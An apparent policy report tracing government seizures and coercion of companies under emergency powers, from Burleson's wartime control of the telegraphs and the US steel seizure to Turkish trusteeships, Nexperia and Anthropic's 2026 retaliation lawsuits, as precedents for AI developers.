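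Control of the wires also let Burleson give orders to individual companies. Purple Motes' *Government takeover of all telephone systems* reports that his orders discriminated against the telegraph and cable businesses of Clarence Mackay, whose company he called a "parasite". His policies also helped AT&T, which owned the Bell system, regain its monopoly. Burleson may have sincerely believed that one network would serve the public better than several, as one post office did. But the effect on Mackay was much the same as if Burleson had intended to favour a competitor.

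The courts gave the objectors little help. In *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919), the Supreme Court upheld federal control and refused to consider whether the president had abused the discretion Congress gave him. The same day, in *Burleson v. Dempcy*, the Court rejected Illinois regulators' attempt to block Burleson's telegraph rates. Mackay's cable company sued separately, but the government returned the cables before the Supreme Court ruled on their seizure.

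Burleson was also deciding which newspapers could use the mail. The Espionage Act of 1917 let the Post Office refuse material that obstructed the war effort. In his *Letter to President Woodrow Wilson* (1920, Marxists Internet Archive), he acknowledged that the department had excluded a number of publications and withdrawn the second-class privilege from some of them. Many papers could not survive without this privilege, a cheap postal rate for periodicals.

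One of the targets was the New York Call, a socialist daily. In October 1917, it warned that officials could crush a paper long before the highest courts had tested the order (Marxists Internet Archive). On 9 January 1919, two months after the fighting ended, the Call applied to get its cheap postal rate back. The department waited five months to hold a hearing, spent another six months without deciding, and refused only after the paper went to court. In the meantime, the Call had to deliver copies by hand or pay for first-class post. The New Republic accused Burleson of stalling to avoid a legal contest (Marxists Internet Archive).

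Burleson did sometimes hold back. He let the literature of the People's Council, an anti-war group, through the mail while its legal status was in doubt, even though he told Wilson that it was "doing much harm to the Government". In 1921, the Supreme Court voted seven to two to uphold his withdrawal of the cheap rate from another socialist paper, the Milwaukee Leader.

Still, wartime needs can't explain why a newspaper had to pay more for postage a year after the armistice. Of the cases in this group, this is the clearest example of officials using wartime authority against political opponents. Burleson withdrew a benefit that the papers' competitors kept, without seizing any property.

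### Montgomery Ward

Sewell Avery, the head of Montgomery Ward, detested trade unions and the New Deal, President Roosevelt's programme of economic reform. According to a hostile account of his record held by the Minnesota Historical Society, the company distributed anti-Roosevelt propaganda to its employees. On 27 April 1944, during the government's seizure of the company, two soldiers carried Avery out of his Chicago office, and a photograph of the scene appeared on front pages across the country. *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) reports that about 60 percent of Americans said in a Gallup poll that the seizure was a mistake.

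The labour dispute behind the photograph was real. *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945), the Seventh Circuit's appeals ruling on the second seizure, recounts the dispute. In 1942, the National War Labor Board, which settled disputes that might disrupt the war effort, ordered the company to accept terms on union membership, seniority and the arbitration of grievances. Avery gave way only after Roosevelt personally told him to. When the resulting contract ran out in December 1943, the company said the union no longer represented most of the workers and refused to extend the contract even for a month while the board checked.

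The workers went on strike on 12 April 1944. Roosevelt told both sides to obey the board, and the union sent its members back to work, but the company still refused. Officials took over the Chicago properties on 26 April and returned them on 9 May, the day the union won an election by a substantial majority. A judge was still considering whether the seizure was lawful, according to the American Heritage Center's *Defiance and Consequences* (2018).

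The legal question was whether Montgomery Ward, which mostly sold goods, counted as a plant "equipped for the manufacture, production, or mining" of useful war materials. Attorney General Francis Biddle thought it did. He pointed out that the company had called itself essential when it wanted scarce supplies, and it did file 35,466 applications for priority treatment. Biddle also claimed that the Constitution let a wartime president take reasonable steps to prevent serious labour trouble, even without a statute.

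In December 1944, workers in Detroit went on strike after the company had ignored more of the board's orders, and the army took over its operations in nine cities. A district judge in Chicago ruled the seizure unlawful. The Seventh Circuit reversed him by two votes to one, using an earlier labour law's broad definition of "production", which included handling and transporting goods. The government returned the properties one minute before midnight on 18 October 1945, the day before its answer was due at the Supreme Court. The justices then vacated the appeals ruling because the case was moot.

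In *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945), Montgomery Ward told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois that the government's real purpose was to enforce board orders that were only advisory. Fairchild and Grossman largely agree in the army's official history, *The Army and Industrial Manpower* (1959). They distinguish the "ostensible grounds" for this and two similar seizures from the "actual motive", which was to protect the board's authority. War production was therefore partly a pretext, but the hidden reason was labour policy, which would also have applied to a company run by a Democrat.

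Other seizures support this reading. Fairchild and Grossman discuss six in detail, three aimed at unions and three at managements. One of the companies was S. A. Woods, a small Boston machinery maker that rejected a board order in 1942. The army brought in another company to run Woods's plants and kept control of them for three years, even after it no longer needed the shells they made. Woods had nothing like Avery's political profile, yet the government treated it more harshly. Willcox and Landis also found that most wartime seizures were little more than formalities that left the existing managers in place, except at companies that had defied the board.

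Few companies took their defiance as far as Avery did. By October 1944, the board had handled about 362,000 cases and sent only 31 to the president, or roughly one in 12,000. Roosevelt does not seem to have been looking for an excuse to act. Preis (1945), a Trotskyist writer with no sympathy for Avery, complained that the administration had tolerated his defiance for more than four years. Roosevelt eventually acted in an election year, and the public disliked it.

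Some officials may have enjoyed seeing Avery carried out of the building, but his politics seem to have mattered mainly because they made him unwilling to compromise. This is only partly reassuring for an AI developer, because a government that reliably punishes defiance will punish its opponents more often than its supporters. Its opponents have more reasons to defy it.

### The steel mills

In December 1951, the steelworkers' union announced it would strike when its contracts expired at the end of the month. Truman asked the union to wait and sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal agency that could only recommend a settlement. In March, the board recommended terms that the union accepted and the companies rejected. The union then called a national strike for 9 April 1952. American troops were fighting in Korea, and nearly every weapon they used contained steel.

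The case moved through the courts very quickly:

- On 8 April, a few hours before the strike, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running them on the government's behalf.
- Truman reported to Congress on 9 April and again on 21 April, but Congress did nothing.
- On 30 April, a federal district judge ordered Sawyer to give up the mills. An appeals court suspended that order the same day.
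- The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May and heard arguments on 12 and 13 May.
- On 2 June, 55 days after the seizure, the court ruled against Truman by six votes to three.

Justice Hugo Black reasoned in the main opinion of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that a president's power to seize property must come from a statute or the Constitution. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of the two statutes that allowed seizures, and it called the procedure in the Defense Production Act "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". That left the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to make laws. Black wrote that being commander in chief did not let President Truman take private property to prevent a labour dispute from stopping production.

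Justice Felix Frankfurter noted that Congress had authorised seizures at least sixteen times since 1916, always with limits, such as a fixed period or a requirement that negotiations fail first. In 1947, Congress considered giving the president a general power to seize plants during strikes, but the House rejected the idea by more than three to one. Frankfurter thought Congress could hardly have refused that power more clearly.

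Chief Justice Fred Vinson and two colleagues dissented. American forces had suffered more than 108,000 casualties in Korea, and Congress had voted huge sums for weapons that the country could not build without steel. Vinson believed that a president with a duty to carry out the weapons programmes Congress had funded could keep the mills open until Congress acted.

Truman's choice of method did favour the union. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 let him seek a court order delaying the strike for eighty days, but Congress had passed that law over his veto and it was widely seen as hostile to labour, as Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains. He seized the mills instead, which put the pressure on the companies and spared a union movement that supported his party. He also had a respectable reason for not using the Act, since the union had already postponed its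 strike for 99 days while the board worked, longer than the Act could have required.

None of this shows that Truman wanted to punish the steel companies for their politics. Even Frankfurter, who voted against him, accepted that Truman was trying to avert danger to the country. Justice William Douglas worried more about later presidents. He wrote that a "kindly President" had used the power to raise wages, but another might use it to hold wages down and "curb trade-unionists". After the ruling, the companies got their mills back and the workers went on strike for about seven weeks.

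The decision protects companies against a president who acts without legal authority, but much less against one who has authority and a bad motive, because the majority did not have to consider Truman's motives.

### Jackson's three categories

Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become more influential than Black's. He argued that how much power a president has depends on what Congress has said about the subject, and he divided cases into three groups.

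1. Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest, and anyone who challenges him has a heavy burden. An order under the Defense Production Act telling an AI developer to serve the military before its other customers would belong here.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend more on events than on legal theory. A presidential order to shut down an escaped AI model would probably belong here, since no current statute clearly allows or forbids it.
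3. The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. His power is then at its "lowest ebb". Suppose Congress debated a bill to let him take over a developer's data centres in an emergency and voted it down, and he took them over anyway. That would be very close to the steel case.

Lawyers can disagree about which group a case belongs to. If the government seized a developer's data centres, the developer would say the seizure belongs in the third group because Congress withdrew the power when it let the Defense Production Act's requisition title expire. The government would answer that letting a power lapse is different from refusing it, so the second group fits better. The developer would probably have the stronger argument if the president relied only on his constitutional powers, since Congress has left the title expired for seven decades, which looks deliberate.

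When the government relies on a statute, as it did in most of its dispute with Anthropic, it will claim to be in the first group. The question is then whether the statute covers what officials did, or whether they violated a constitutional right such as free speech.

Justice Jackson had defended the government's seizure of an aircraft plant in 1941, when he was Roosevelt's attorney general. When Truman's lawyers cited that seizure to him as precedent, he replied that a judge could not treat an advocate's statements as authority, "even if the advocate was himself".

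### Routine orders and the ventilator order

Most uses of emergency production powers are nothing like these seizures. The Defense Department issues about 300,000 priority-rated orders a year under the Defense Production Act, according to a supplier guide from the contractor General Dynamics Mission Systems. The Defense Logistics Agency's *The Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* says that this purchasing agency alone manages more than 300,000 rated orders, so the department's total may now be higher, though the two figures may not count the same thing.

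The vast majority of the department's contracts carry the lower of two ratings, and very few programmes get the higher one, according to the *DPA Title I One Pager for Industry* from NDIA, a defence industry association. For most suppliers, then, a rated order is an ordinary sale that is filled ahead of most other orders.

Officials have issued so many orders in the past decade that a thousand abusive ones would be only about one in 3,000. Defenders can therefore fairly say that political abuse must be a tiny share of the total, but we learn very little from that. Officials also have no reason to coerce a company that wants the government's business. It is more useful to compare political abuse with other contested interventions, which are far fewer. Blackman's book on presidential seizures in labour disputes lists 71.

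The government used a routine power when it issued its 2020 order to General Motors, but it did so during a public quarrel. About nine days before the order, the company had put hundreds of workers on an urgent project to build ventilators for coronavirus patients, according to *How GM's ventilator plan went from Trump praise to doghouse within days* (Krisher, 2020). On 27 March, GM confirmed that it would build them with Ventec, a medical equipment company.

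Hours before he invoked the Defense Production Act against General Motors, President Trump attacked the company on Twitter. He said it had promised 40,000 ventilators and was now offering only 6,000 by late April, at "top dollar". The Nation Thailand's *Trump orders GM to manufacture ventilators under the Defense Production Act* quotes him as adding, "Always a mess with Mary B.", meaning the chief executive, Mary Barra. Deadline Detroit (2020) reports that he also demanded the company reopen its "stupidly abandoned" factory in Lordstown, Ohio, and that General Motors denied his claims.

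Trump's formal explanation was calmer. In a statement quoted in Clark's *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to force GM to make ventilators* (2020), he called the negotiations "productive" but said the virus was too urgent for normal contracting. The White House's *Order Under the Defense Production Act Regarding General Motors Company* (2020) was based on the national emergency he had declared two weeks earlier and did not mention Barra or Lordstown.

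The quarrel is good evidence that Trump was irritated with General Motors, but it does little to show a political vendetta. Hospitals feared running out of ventilators, and the talks had reportedly stalled over a cost of about $1 billion, according to The Drive's *President Trump Apparently Orders GM to Make Ventilators* (2020). General Motors had also sided with the administration in 2019 in a lawsuit over California's car emission rules, so it was hardly an opponent. Within a week, Trump also used the Defense Production Act to help six other ventilator makers get parts.

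On the other hand, Trump had questioned the need for so many machines only a day before the order, and the company had already agreed to build them. The order may have helped the government bargain over the price, and it let the president take credit for production that was about to start. General Motors suffered little beyond the insults. It received a contract for 30,000 ventilators in April and finished the work around the end of August.

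### What the famous cases leave out

These cases can't show how often officials abuse emergency powers. People remember them because a company fought back, a judge ruled or a photographer was present. Political fights attract that kind of attention, so a list of famous cases probably overstates how often politics was involved. It may also leave out abuses of small companies that could not afford a lawsuit.

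Threats are even harder to count. In 1942, Avery obeyed a letter from Roosevelt, and if he had done the same in 1944, hardly anyone would know about the dispute. On the day of the General Motors order, Trump also told Ford to "GET GOING ON VENTILATORS, FAST!!!!!!", and no order to Ford followed. That message is on record because Trump posted it publicly. A phone call would have put the same pressure on Ford and might have left no record.

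The motives were also too mixed to sort the cases into political and honest. Burleson wanted to keep the wires working, but he also wanted the government to own them. Truman wanted steel for the army and did not want to use a law that his allies hated. Roosevelt's officials gave war production as their reason when they were mostly protecting a labour board. They could just as easily have used the same deception against a company whose opinions they disliked.

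The seizures are also limited as evidence about AI because in each of them, as in the ventilator order, the government wanted the company's product and had to keep the business working to get it. This gave the owners some protection, since a president who needs steel has little to gain from ruining a steelmaker. An official who bans a company's product has no such reason for restraint. The closest precedent here for the exclusion of Anthropic is therefore Burleson's treatment of the socialist newspapers. He needed nothing they produced, and the cost of postage could damage them while they waited for an answer.

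## When governments abroad took control of critical or strategic firms

Some governments abroad have taken over companies because they disliked what those companies produced, whereas President Truman wanted to keep the steel mills running. In 2015, Turkey put trustees in charge of newspapers and broadcasters that criticized the government, and India targeted a hostile newspaper group during its Emergency of 1975 to 1977. Hungary's takeover of a box maker in 2020 is harder to classify. The Dutch government had a better case for intervening in the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, although the intervention proved expensive.

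### Turkey's trustees

On 26 October 2015, six days before a general election, a Turkish court appointed trustees to run the conglomerate Koza İpek in place of its owners. According to Al-Monitor (2015), Ankara's chief prosecutor had asked for the order, which covered 22 companies, including two newspapers and two television channels. The authorities also issued an arrest warrant for the owner, Akın İpek, accusing him of leading a terrorist organisation linked to Fethullah Gülen, a US-based preacher and former ally of President Erdoğan.

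Two days later, police broke the gates of the company's Istanbul building, used water cannons and tear gas on protesters, and shut down live broadcasts, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *CPJ condemns Turkish raids, takeover of critical Koza İpek news outlets* (2015). *Turkish judiciary seizes major media group* (Denti, 2015) reports that the trustees came from a media group that supported the governing party. The two newspapers had strongly criticized the government, but their editorial line reversed overnight, according to Al-Monitor.

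A prosecutor may well need control of a company's accounts to investigate terrorist financing, but he doesn't need to change what its newspapers print about the president. Amnesty International's *Turkey* (2015) called the takeover a blow to freedom of expression just before a crucial vote. The outlets closed permanently on 29 February 2016. Days later, another court put trustees in charge of the owner of Zaman, a newspaper also critical of the government (Human Rights Watch, *Turkey*, 2016).

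Turkey had not yet declared an emergency. The authorities needed only a prosecutor, a judge and a charge of terrorism, which Turkish law defined broadly. New managers could slant an AI model just as quickly, and its users would be less likely to notice than newspaper readers are.

On 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow the government. The government blamed the Gülen movement, which denies any involvement, and declared a state of emergency within a week. A decree of 27 July closed media outlets and gave their property to the Treasury without payment. Judges continued to appoint trustees for companies, but a decree of 1 September transferred the trustees' powers to the Savings Deposit Insurance Fund (SDIF), a state agency that had mostly dealt with failed banks until then.

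The Stockholm Center for Freedom, a group of exiled critics, cites figures from Turkey's state news agency showing that the authorities seized 784 companies. Their assets at the time of takeover came to 42.3 billion lira, or about $14 billion. SDIF's *Annual Report 2025* gives more recent totals:

- At the end of 2025, the fund was trustee of 949 companies. In September of that year, they had about 49,000 employees and assets of 880 billion lira, roughly $20 billion.
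- Courts had fully revoked the trusteeships of 731 companies.
- Confiscation had become final for 204 companies.
- Of 177 media outlets closed by decree, 151 remained closed.

The growth in lira terms since 2016 is largely due to inflation, and the 949 companies include some taken over long after the coup attempt for other reasons. A Financial Times investigation, cited in the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey seized $1.8 billion in assets in the first 10 months* (2025), found that recent takeovers included large business groups such as Can Holding and Ciner.

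If the 949 do not include the 731, courts released about four companies in ten. That is too many to dismiss judicial review in Turkey as a sham, but the total doesn't show how long the owners waited or how much of their business was left. In 2017, the government created a commission to hear appeals against measures it had imposed by decree, including the media closures, but company owners had to go back to the courts because judges had ordered the trusteeships.

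The fund presents itself as a careful manager. In 2018, its chairman said that turnover at the companies had grown by an average of 12 percent and that the fund had settled a 5 billion lira debt at one of them, the manufacturer Naksan (Çelik Nacar, 2018, *Trustee-run local firms see 12 percent growth in turnover*). Even if the companies were well run, their owners did not benefit. The state kept Koza İpek, whose gold mining made it valuable apart from its newspapers. In August 2024, a presidential decree moved twelve of the group's companies into Turkey's sovereign wealth fund (Hürriyet Daily News, *Treasury-held shares of 12 companies transferred to TVF*).

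### India and the Indian Express

On 12 June 1975, an Indian court found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of election malpractice and barred her from elected office for six years. She stayed in office while she appealed but could not vote in Parliament, according to Outlook India's *Dark Chapter & Worse*. On 25 June, the president proclaimed an emergency, stating that "internal disturbances" threatened the country's security (quoted by Justice Chawla in a later court ruling). The newspaper columnist Jit points out that Gandhi went to the president without first calling a cabinet meeting. The Shah Commission, an inquiry set up by the next government, found that she had had time to call one.

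That night, police arrested opposition leaders across the country. The censorship rules were not ready, so Delhi's lieutenant governor told the head of the electricity company to cut power to the newspaper offices. The Leaflet's *Predicament of the press during the Emergency* (2022) quotes the commission's finding that he gave the order orally. The company had no legal authority to disconnect a customer without notice. Two papers in a neighbouring municipal area still had power and printed, though one produced only a couple of thousand copies.

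Formal censorship soon followed. The chief censor later testified that he had suggested having government lawyers check his guidelines. V. C. Shukla, the information minister, told him to worry about such formalities only if somebody went to court. Shukla had his officials grade newspapers as friendly, neutral or hostile. The government then withdrew advertising from hostile papers and gave friendly ones more than their share. The National Herald, a friendly paper, earned three times as much from advertising in 1976–77 as two years earlier, although its circulation had fallen steeply.

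Officials rated the Indian Express "continuously hostile". Its owner, Ramnath Goenka, had been media adviser to the opposition campaign against Gandhi. *How Ramnath Goenka Refused to Compromise the Indian Express during the Emergency* (Kapoor, 2015) describes how the government tried to get control of his company without formally seizing it.

A minister first suggested that Goenka sell his papers to the governing party or its nominees. When he refused, officials opened investigations and threatened to detain his son and daughter-in-law. Goenka accepted a new board in December 1975. He chose five of its eleven members, and the other six came from a government list. In April 1976, while he was recovering from a heart attack, the board forced out his editor. Goenka later removed the board on a technicality, because the shareholders had never ratified the government's nominees. Russia used similar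 pressure in 2000, when it jailed the media owner Vladimir Gusinskiy and pressed him to sell.

The government then tried to cut off the paper's funding and stop it from printing. It told the Punjab National Bank not to lend the company working capital or money for newsprint. In October 1976, city officials arrived with police and sealed the printing press over unpaid municipal taxes. Official agencies also brought some 320 prosecutions against Goenka around the country, and he had to attend the hearings in person.

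The courts helped Goenka several times. The Delhi High Court suspended the sealing of the press because the tax debt was in dispute and another of his companies owned the building. He also challenged an order that made the paper submit its pages to censors before printing, and the government withdrew it after four and a half months. But by then the Express was nearly out of money. Two small magazines also won rulings against the censors, but waiting for a judgment was much harder for a daily paper, which had to sell copies every morning.

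Kapoor worked for the Express, so her account is sympathetic to Goenka. Some of the tax claims against him may have been genuine. The strongest evidence of political use is the grading of newspapers, because officials testified about it and their notes survive. The Punjab National Bank treated a friendly publisher very differently. According to The Hindu's *An overdraft for a ‘special case’*, it gave Associated Journals, publisher of the National Herald, an unsecured overdraft, although the company had never banked there. The Shah Commission held the bank's T. R. Tuli solely responsible for that decision, so it is weaker evidence against the government.

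Gandhi called an election in January 1977 and lost, and the emergency ended on 21 March. She returned to power in 1980, and within weeks Delhi's new lieutenant governor was investigating the Express's new building. The city threatened to demolish it. In *Express Newspapers Private Limited & Others v. Union Of India*, Sen (1985) found the facts "rather disturbing", and the Supreme Court quashed the notices. This time officials had used only planning rules and the terms of a lease, so the newspaper was still in danger after the emergency ended.

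### Hungary and Kartonpack

Hungary declared a state of danger over the coronavirus on 11 March 2020. On 30 March, parliament passed an Authorization Act that let the government suspend laws or depart from them by decree. By mid-April, the government had assigned military task forces to 104 companies. A decree also let the defence minister label almost any company "critical" within two days, without an assessment or a right of appeal, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Update on military supervision of private companies under COVID-19* (2020).

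Kartonpack, a box maker listed on the Budapest stock exchange, came under much tighter control than the others. The government signed a decree at 10:48 on the morning of 17 April, and it took effect at eleven. A commissioner answerable to the prime minister could make decisions that had belonged to the shareholders and the board. He could also cancel the company's contracts and stop its lawyers from representing it.

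The government called Kartonpack strategically important during the epidemic, which had some basis, since food and medicines need packaging. But the decree did not explain why the state had to replace the owners to maintain supply. The Helsinki Committee, a human rights group that often criticises the government, says the press had for years described the company's shares as a target for the governing party's business allies and for the state.

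The law firm Lakatos Köves' *Government uses emergency powers to take over management of a public company* (2020) describes that fight in more detail. The authorities had seized the majority shareholder's stake of more than 60 percent in a criminal case but had not enforced the seizure. Another investor, with over 30 percent, could not vote because he was accused of insider trading. The firm says one possible reading is that the government used emergency law to resolve this dispute without making the takeover offer that securities law normally requires.

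If so, the government used a health emergency to win a property dispute. Kartonpack was not a media company, and there is no sign that it had criticised anyone in power. The case is also less certain than the Turkish and Indian ones, because no court or inquiry has established the motive and the critics disagree on the facts. The Helsinki Committee counts Kartonpack among the companies with military task forces, but Lakatos Köves says it was never on that list.

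Hungarian law entitled the company to full and prompt compensation. But the authority that ordered the takeover would decide the claim first, and the firm warned that courts rarely awarded damages for harm caused by legislation. By the time the state of danger ended in June 2020, parliament had written similar powers over critical companies into permanent law for use in any future state of danger.

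### The Netherlands and Nexperia

Nexperia, which is based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers need in large numbers. According to the law firm CMS, the Dutch economy ministry believed that Nexperia was breaking its agreements with the government and feared that knowledge and production would move to China. On 30 September 2025, the minister issued an order under the Goods Availability Act of 1952. Nobody had invoked the Act since 1952, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025).

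For a year, Nexperia could not move parts of its business, dismiss executives or make major strategic decisions without the government's approval (Saha, 2025, *Dutch government lifts controls on Nexperia*). The minister did not install new managers. A week later, the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles disputes inside companies, held an emergency hearing and found "valid reasons to doubt sound management" under the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia CEO suspended after Dutch intervention, China exports blocked* (2025). The court suspended Zhang and took away Wingtech's voting rights.

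The two decisions were legally separate, and the court could have embarrassed the minister by finding nothing wrong with the company. Nexperia's other directors had considered going to court before the minister stepped in, so the complaint about Zhang did not come only from politicians. This is the best evidence in the case that the minister's intervention was not a pretext.

China retaliated by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which assemble and test its products. Carmakers around the world ran short of chips. On 19 November, after talks with China, the minister, Vincent Karremans, suspended his order, which had lasted seven weeks. He called the suspension "a constructive step" in a statement quoted in Automotive Logistics' *Dutch government suspends order seizing control of Nexperia*.

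The court's measures remained in force, so Wingtech did not get control back. On 11 February 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation into Nexperia and kept Zhang suspended. *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe, keeps interim controls in place* (Vimal, 2026) reports that Wingtech objected. From the owner's side, the case looks less restrained than the seven-week order suggests, since Wingtech lost its votes in October and still did not have them four months later.

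The Dutch government's intervention was partly political, because it was worried about China. But it had no domestic critic to silence, and it backed down when the costs rose. Even an intervention made in good faith can do harm, as this one did to carmakers.

### Comparing the cases

| | Turkey | India | Hungary | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the finding | Judges, at prosecutors' request, and the government for media closures | The prime minister through the president, then ministers and local officials | The government, by decree | The minister, with a court making its own finding about the management |
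| Could a court suspend it? | Yes, and courts ended 731 trusteeships | Yes, and judges stopped several measures | In theory, with poor prospects | The minister suspended it himself |
| Did it expire? | Parliament has extended the trustee power to 2030 | Only after Gandhi lost an election | The emergency ended, but similar powers became permanent | It had a one-year limit and lasted seven weeks |
| Was the owner paid? | Not for closed media outlets | No, though Goenka kept his company | The law promised payment, but the government judged the claim first | No takeover payment, since Wingtech kept its shares |
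| Were media firms hit first? | Nearly, since a bank linked to Gülen came five months earlier | Yes, on the first night | No | No |

Access to a court only partly distinguishes these cases. A judge approved the takeover of Koza İpek at the outset, and Indian judges repeatedly ruled for the Express without stopping the campaign against it. The Dutch court, by contrast, heard a separate complaint about how Zhang ran the company and reached its own conclusion. That kind of review protects a company much more than a judge's check that the paperwork is in order.

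We can learn even less from compensation. Hungary's promise was the best on paper, even though its government may have wanted the company itself. Readers of the Express would have lost an independent newspaper however much Goenka was paid for it.

Time limits are more useful, but an end date on an emergency declaration protects companies only if the powers lapse with it. The Dutch order had an end date from the start, and Canada ended its 2022 emergency, under which banks froze protesters' accounts, after nine days. Turkey ended its state of emergency in 2018, but parliament kept the trustee power in force for three more years, then another three. In 2025 it authorised new appointments for five years. Hungary also ended its emergency but kept the powers.

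Early action against the media is the clearest sign that a government wants to silence critics. Officials can have honest reasons to act against a broadcaster, though, and looking for this sign would not have identified the Kartonpack case, where the suspected motive was property. Early action against AI developers could be a similar sign because people ask their models about politics, even though developers are not news organisations.

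Whom the new managers answered to may separate the cases better than the features in the table. Koza İpek's trustees reportedly came from a pro-government media group. The government's nominees to the Express board included a school friend of Gandhi's son Sanjay, and Kartonpack's commissioner reported to the prime minister. At Nexperia, by contrast, a court decided who would control the shares. The US government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 does not fit this pattern, because officials shut the company out of government work without trying to run it.

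Four countries are far too few to prove any of this. If three of the cases were political, the Dutch one was not, and a coin toss decided whether each of the five features was present in each country, there would be about a 28 percent chance that at least one feature appeared in exactly the three political cases. The countries also differ in much more than their laws. The Netherlands has independent courts and a government that can lose power, which may explain both why its law had limits and why the minister respected them. If so, a country that copied the Dutch one-year limit without the courts might get very little from it.

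## Can courts tell a pretext from a security judgement?

The Dutch court in the Nexperia case formed its own view of how the chief executive ran the company. American judges rarely go that far when an official cites national security. They usually ask whether a statute allowed the act and whether the official followed the required steps, and they can often answer without deciding whether the official was sincere. But a retaliation claim requires the judge to make a finding about motive. Two courts did so in Anthropic's lawsuits in 2026 and reached opposite answers within a month of each other.

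### The test for retaliation

Judge Rita Lin applied the standard test in her final ruling of 27 August, the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). A company that accuses officials of punishing its speech must first prove three things:

1. The First Amendment protected what the company said or did.
2. The government's response would deter an ordinarily determined person from speaking again.
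3. The speech was a substantial motivating factor in that response.

The government must then show that it would have acted the same way without any wish to retaliate. Showing that it had the legal power to act is not enough. Suppose an agency cancels an outspoken supplier's contract over a late delivery. If the agency routinely forgives quiet suppliers for the same delay, it loses the case, even though the contract allowed it to cancel.

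To tell a pretext from a security judgement, a judge has to work out how the same officials would have treated a company that kept quiet. It makes sense for the government to bear the burden of proving that it would have treated that company the same way, because it knows its own reasons. But judges are reluctant to question official predictions of danger, so in a security case the government may need very little evidence to meet that burden.

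The government also has more freedom when it acts as an employer or customer. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), which involved a teacher who had criticised his school board, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh an employee's interest in speaking against the employer's interest in running an efficient service. The Court extended this approach to contractors in 1996, in a case brought by a Kansas rubbish collector who had criticised county officials. A department may therefore be able to drop a supplier whose public attacks make it impossible to work together, although it could not fine an ordinary citizen for the same words.

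Lin decided that the contractor rule didn't apply to Anthropic, because the government had gone well beyond a customer's powers when it barred the company from every agency and told other businesses to stop dealing with it. The government's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the rule covers only decisions about keeping or ending a contract. Lin added that the government would have lost under the rule too, because the penalties were much broader than the risk the government described.

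### Informal coercion and *NRA v. Vullo*

Officials can also punish a speaker by pressuring its business partners. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had done this after a school shooting in 2018. The group said she privately told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would go easier on its other violations if it stopped insuring gun groups.

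The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the group could proceed with its case. Officials may criticise an organisation and urge others to avoid it, but they may not threaten those others with government penalties to punish or suppress the organisation's views. To tell persuasion from a threat, judges look at the official's tone, the official's power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

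A secondary boycott of an outspoken company fits this rule closely, since the official uses power over contractors to hurt the company. Lin also cited *Vullo* in response to the government's argument that its dispute with Anthropic was about contract terms and involved no speech. The Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument in *Vullo*, holding that pressure on a group's "business practices and relationships" could still violate the First Amendment.

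The ruling would probably not cover the delay of GPT-5.6. OpenAI could argue that it took the government's request as a threat, since Commerce had forced two Anthropic models off the market two weeks earlier. But it would also have to show that officials wanted to suppress its views, and nobody has suggested that they did. *Vullo* offers little prospect of compensation either. The Supreme Court had to assume that the group's allegations were true, and in 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo herself was immune from damages because earlier cases had not made the rule clear enough.

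### What the tariff ruling adds

Courts sometimes reject a president's emergency claims. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs under the Act's power to "regulate" imports. The majority held that the word "regulate" did not give him Congress's power to tax imports.

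The tariff ruling is good evidence that the court will limit emergency powers even when a president's central economic policy depends on them. It is much weaker evidence that judges can detect a pretext, because the majority decided what the statute meant and did not rule on whether the emergencies were genuine. The ruling came more than a year after the first tariffs took effect, by which time importers had paid well over $100 billion. President Trump announced a replacement tariff under a different trade law on the day of the ruling.

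The Supreme Court came closer to the problem of pretext in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The commerce secretary said he wanted to add a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights law. The court found this reason contrived because the evidence showed that he had decided to add the question first and then looked for a department to request it. In *Biden v. Texas* (2022), however, the court accepted that an official may prefer an outcome before his staff analyse it. The agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering its decision. In Anthropic's case, Michael wrote his risk memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the designation.

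### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic had to sue in two courts on 9 March because only the appeals court in Washington can hear challenges to actions taken under section 4713, the 2018 supply chain statute. The California case covered everything else: the president's government-wide ban, Hegseth's post announcing a secondary boycott, and the designation under section 3252, the older defence statute.

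Lin called the government's evidence "slim". The government's entire rationale came from a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after both social media posts. All the other supporting documents dated from 2 or 3 March or from the lawsuit itself, except a contractor's background report of 26 February, which contained no evidence of the risks Michael described.

The main risk described in the memorandum was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to do this. A week later, he filed a second declaration that discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

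Lin counted these changes as evidence of pretext. They could also be innocent, since an agency that has misunderstood a technology ought to correct itself, and officials who write a risk assessment in a hurry make mistakes. But an honest agency that lost its main reason for a penalty would normally reconsider it. The department kept the designation unchanged and defended it with what had been a secondary reason.

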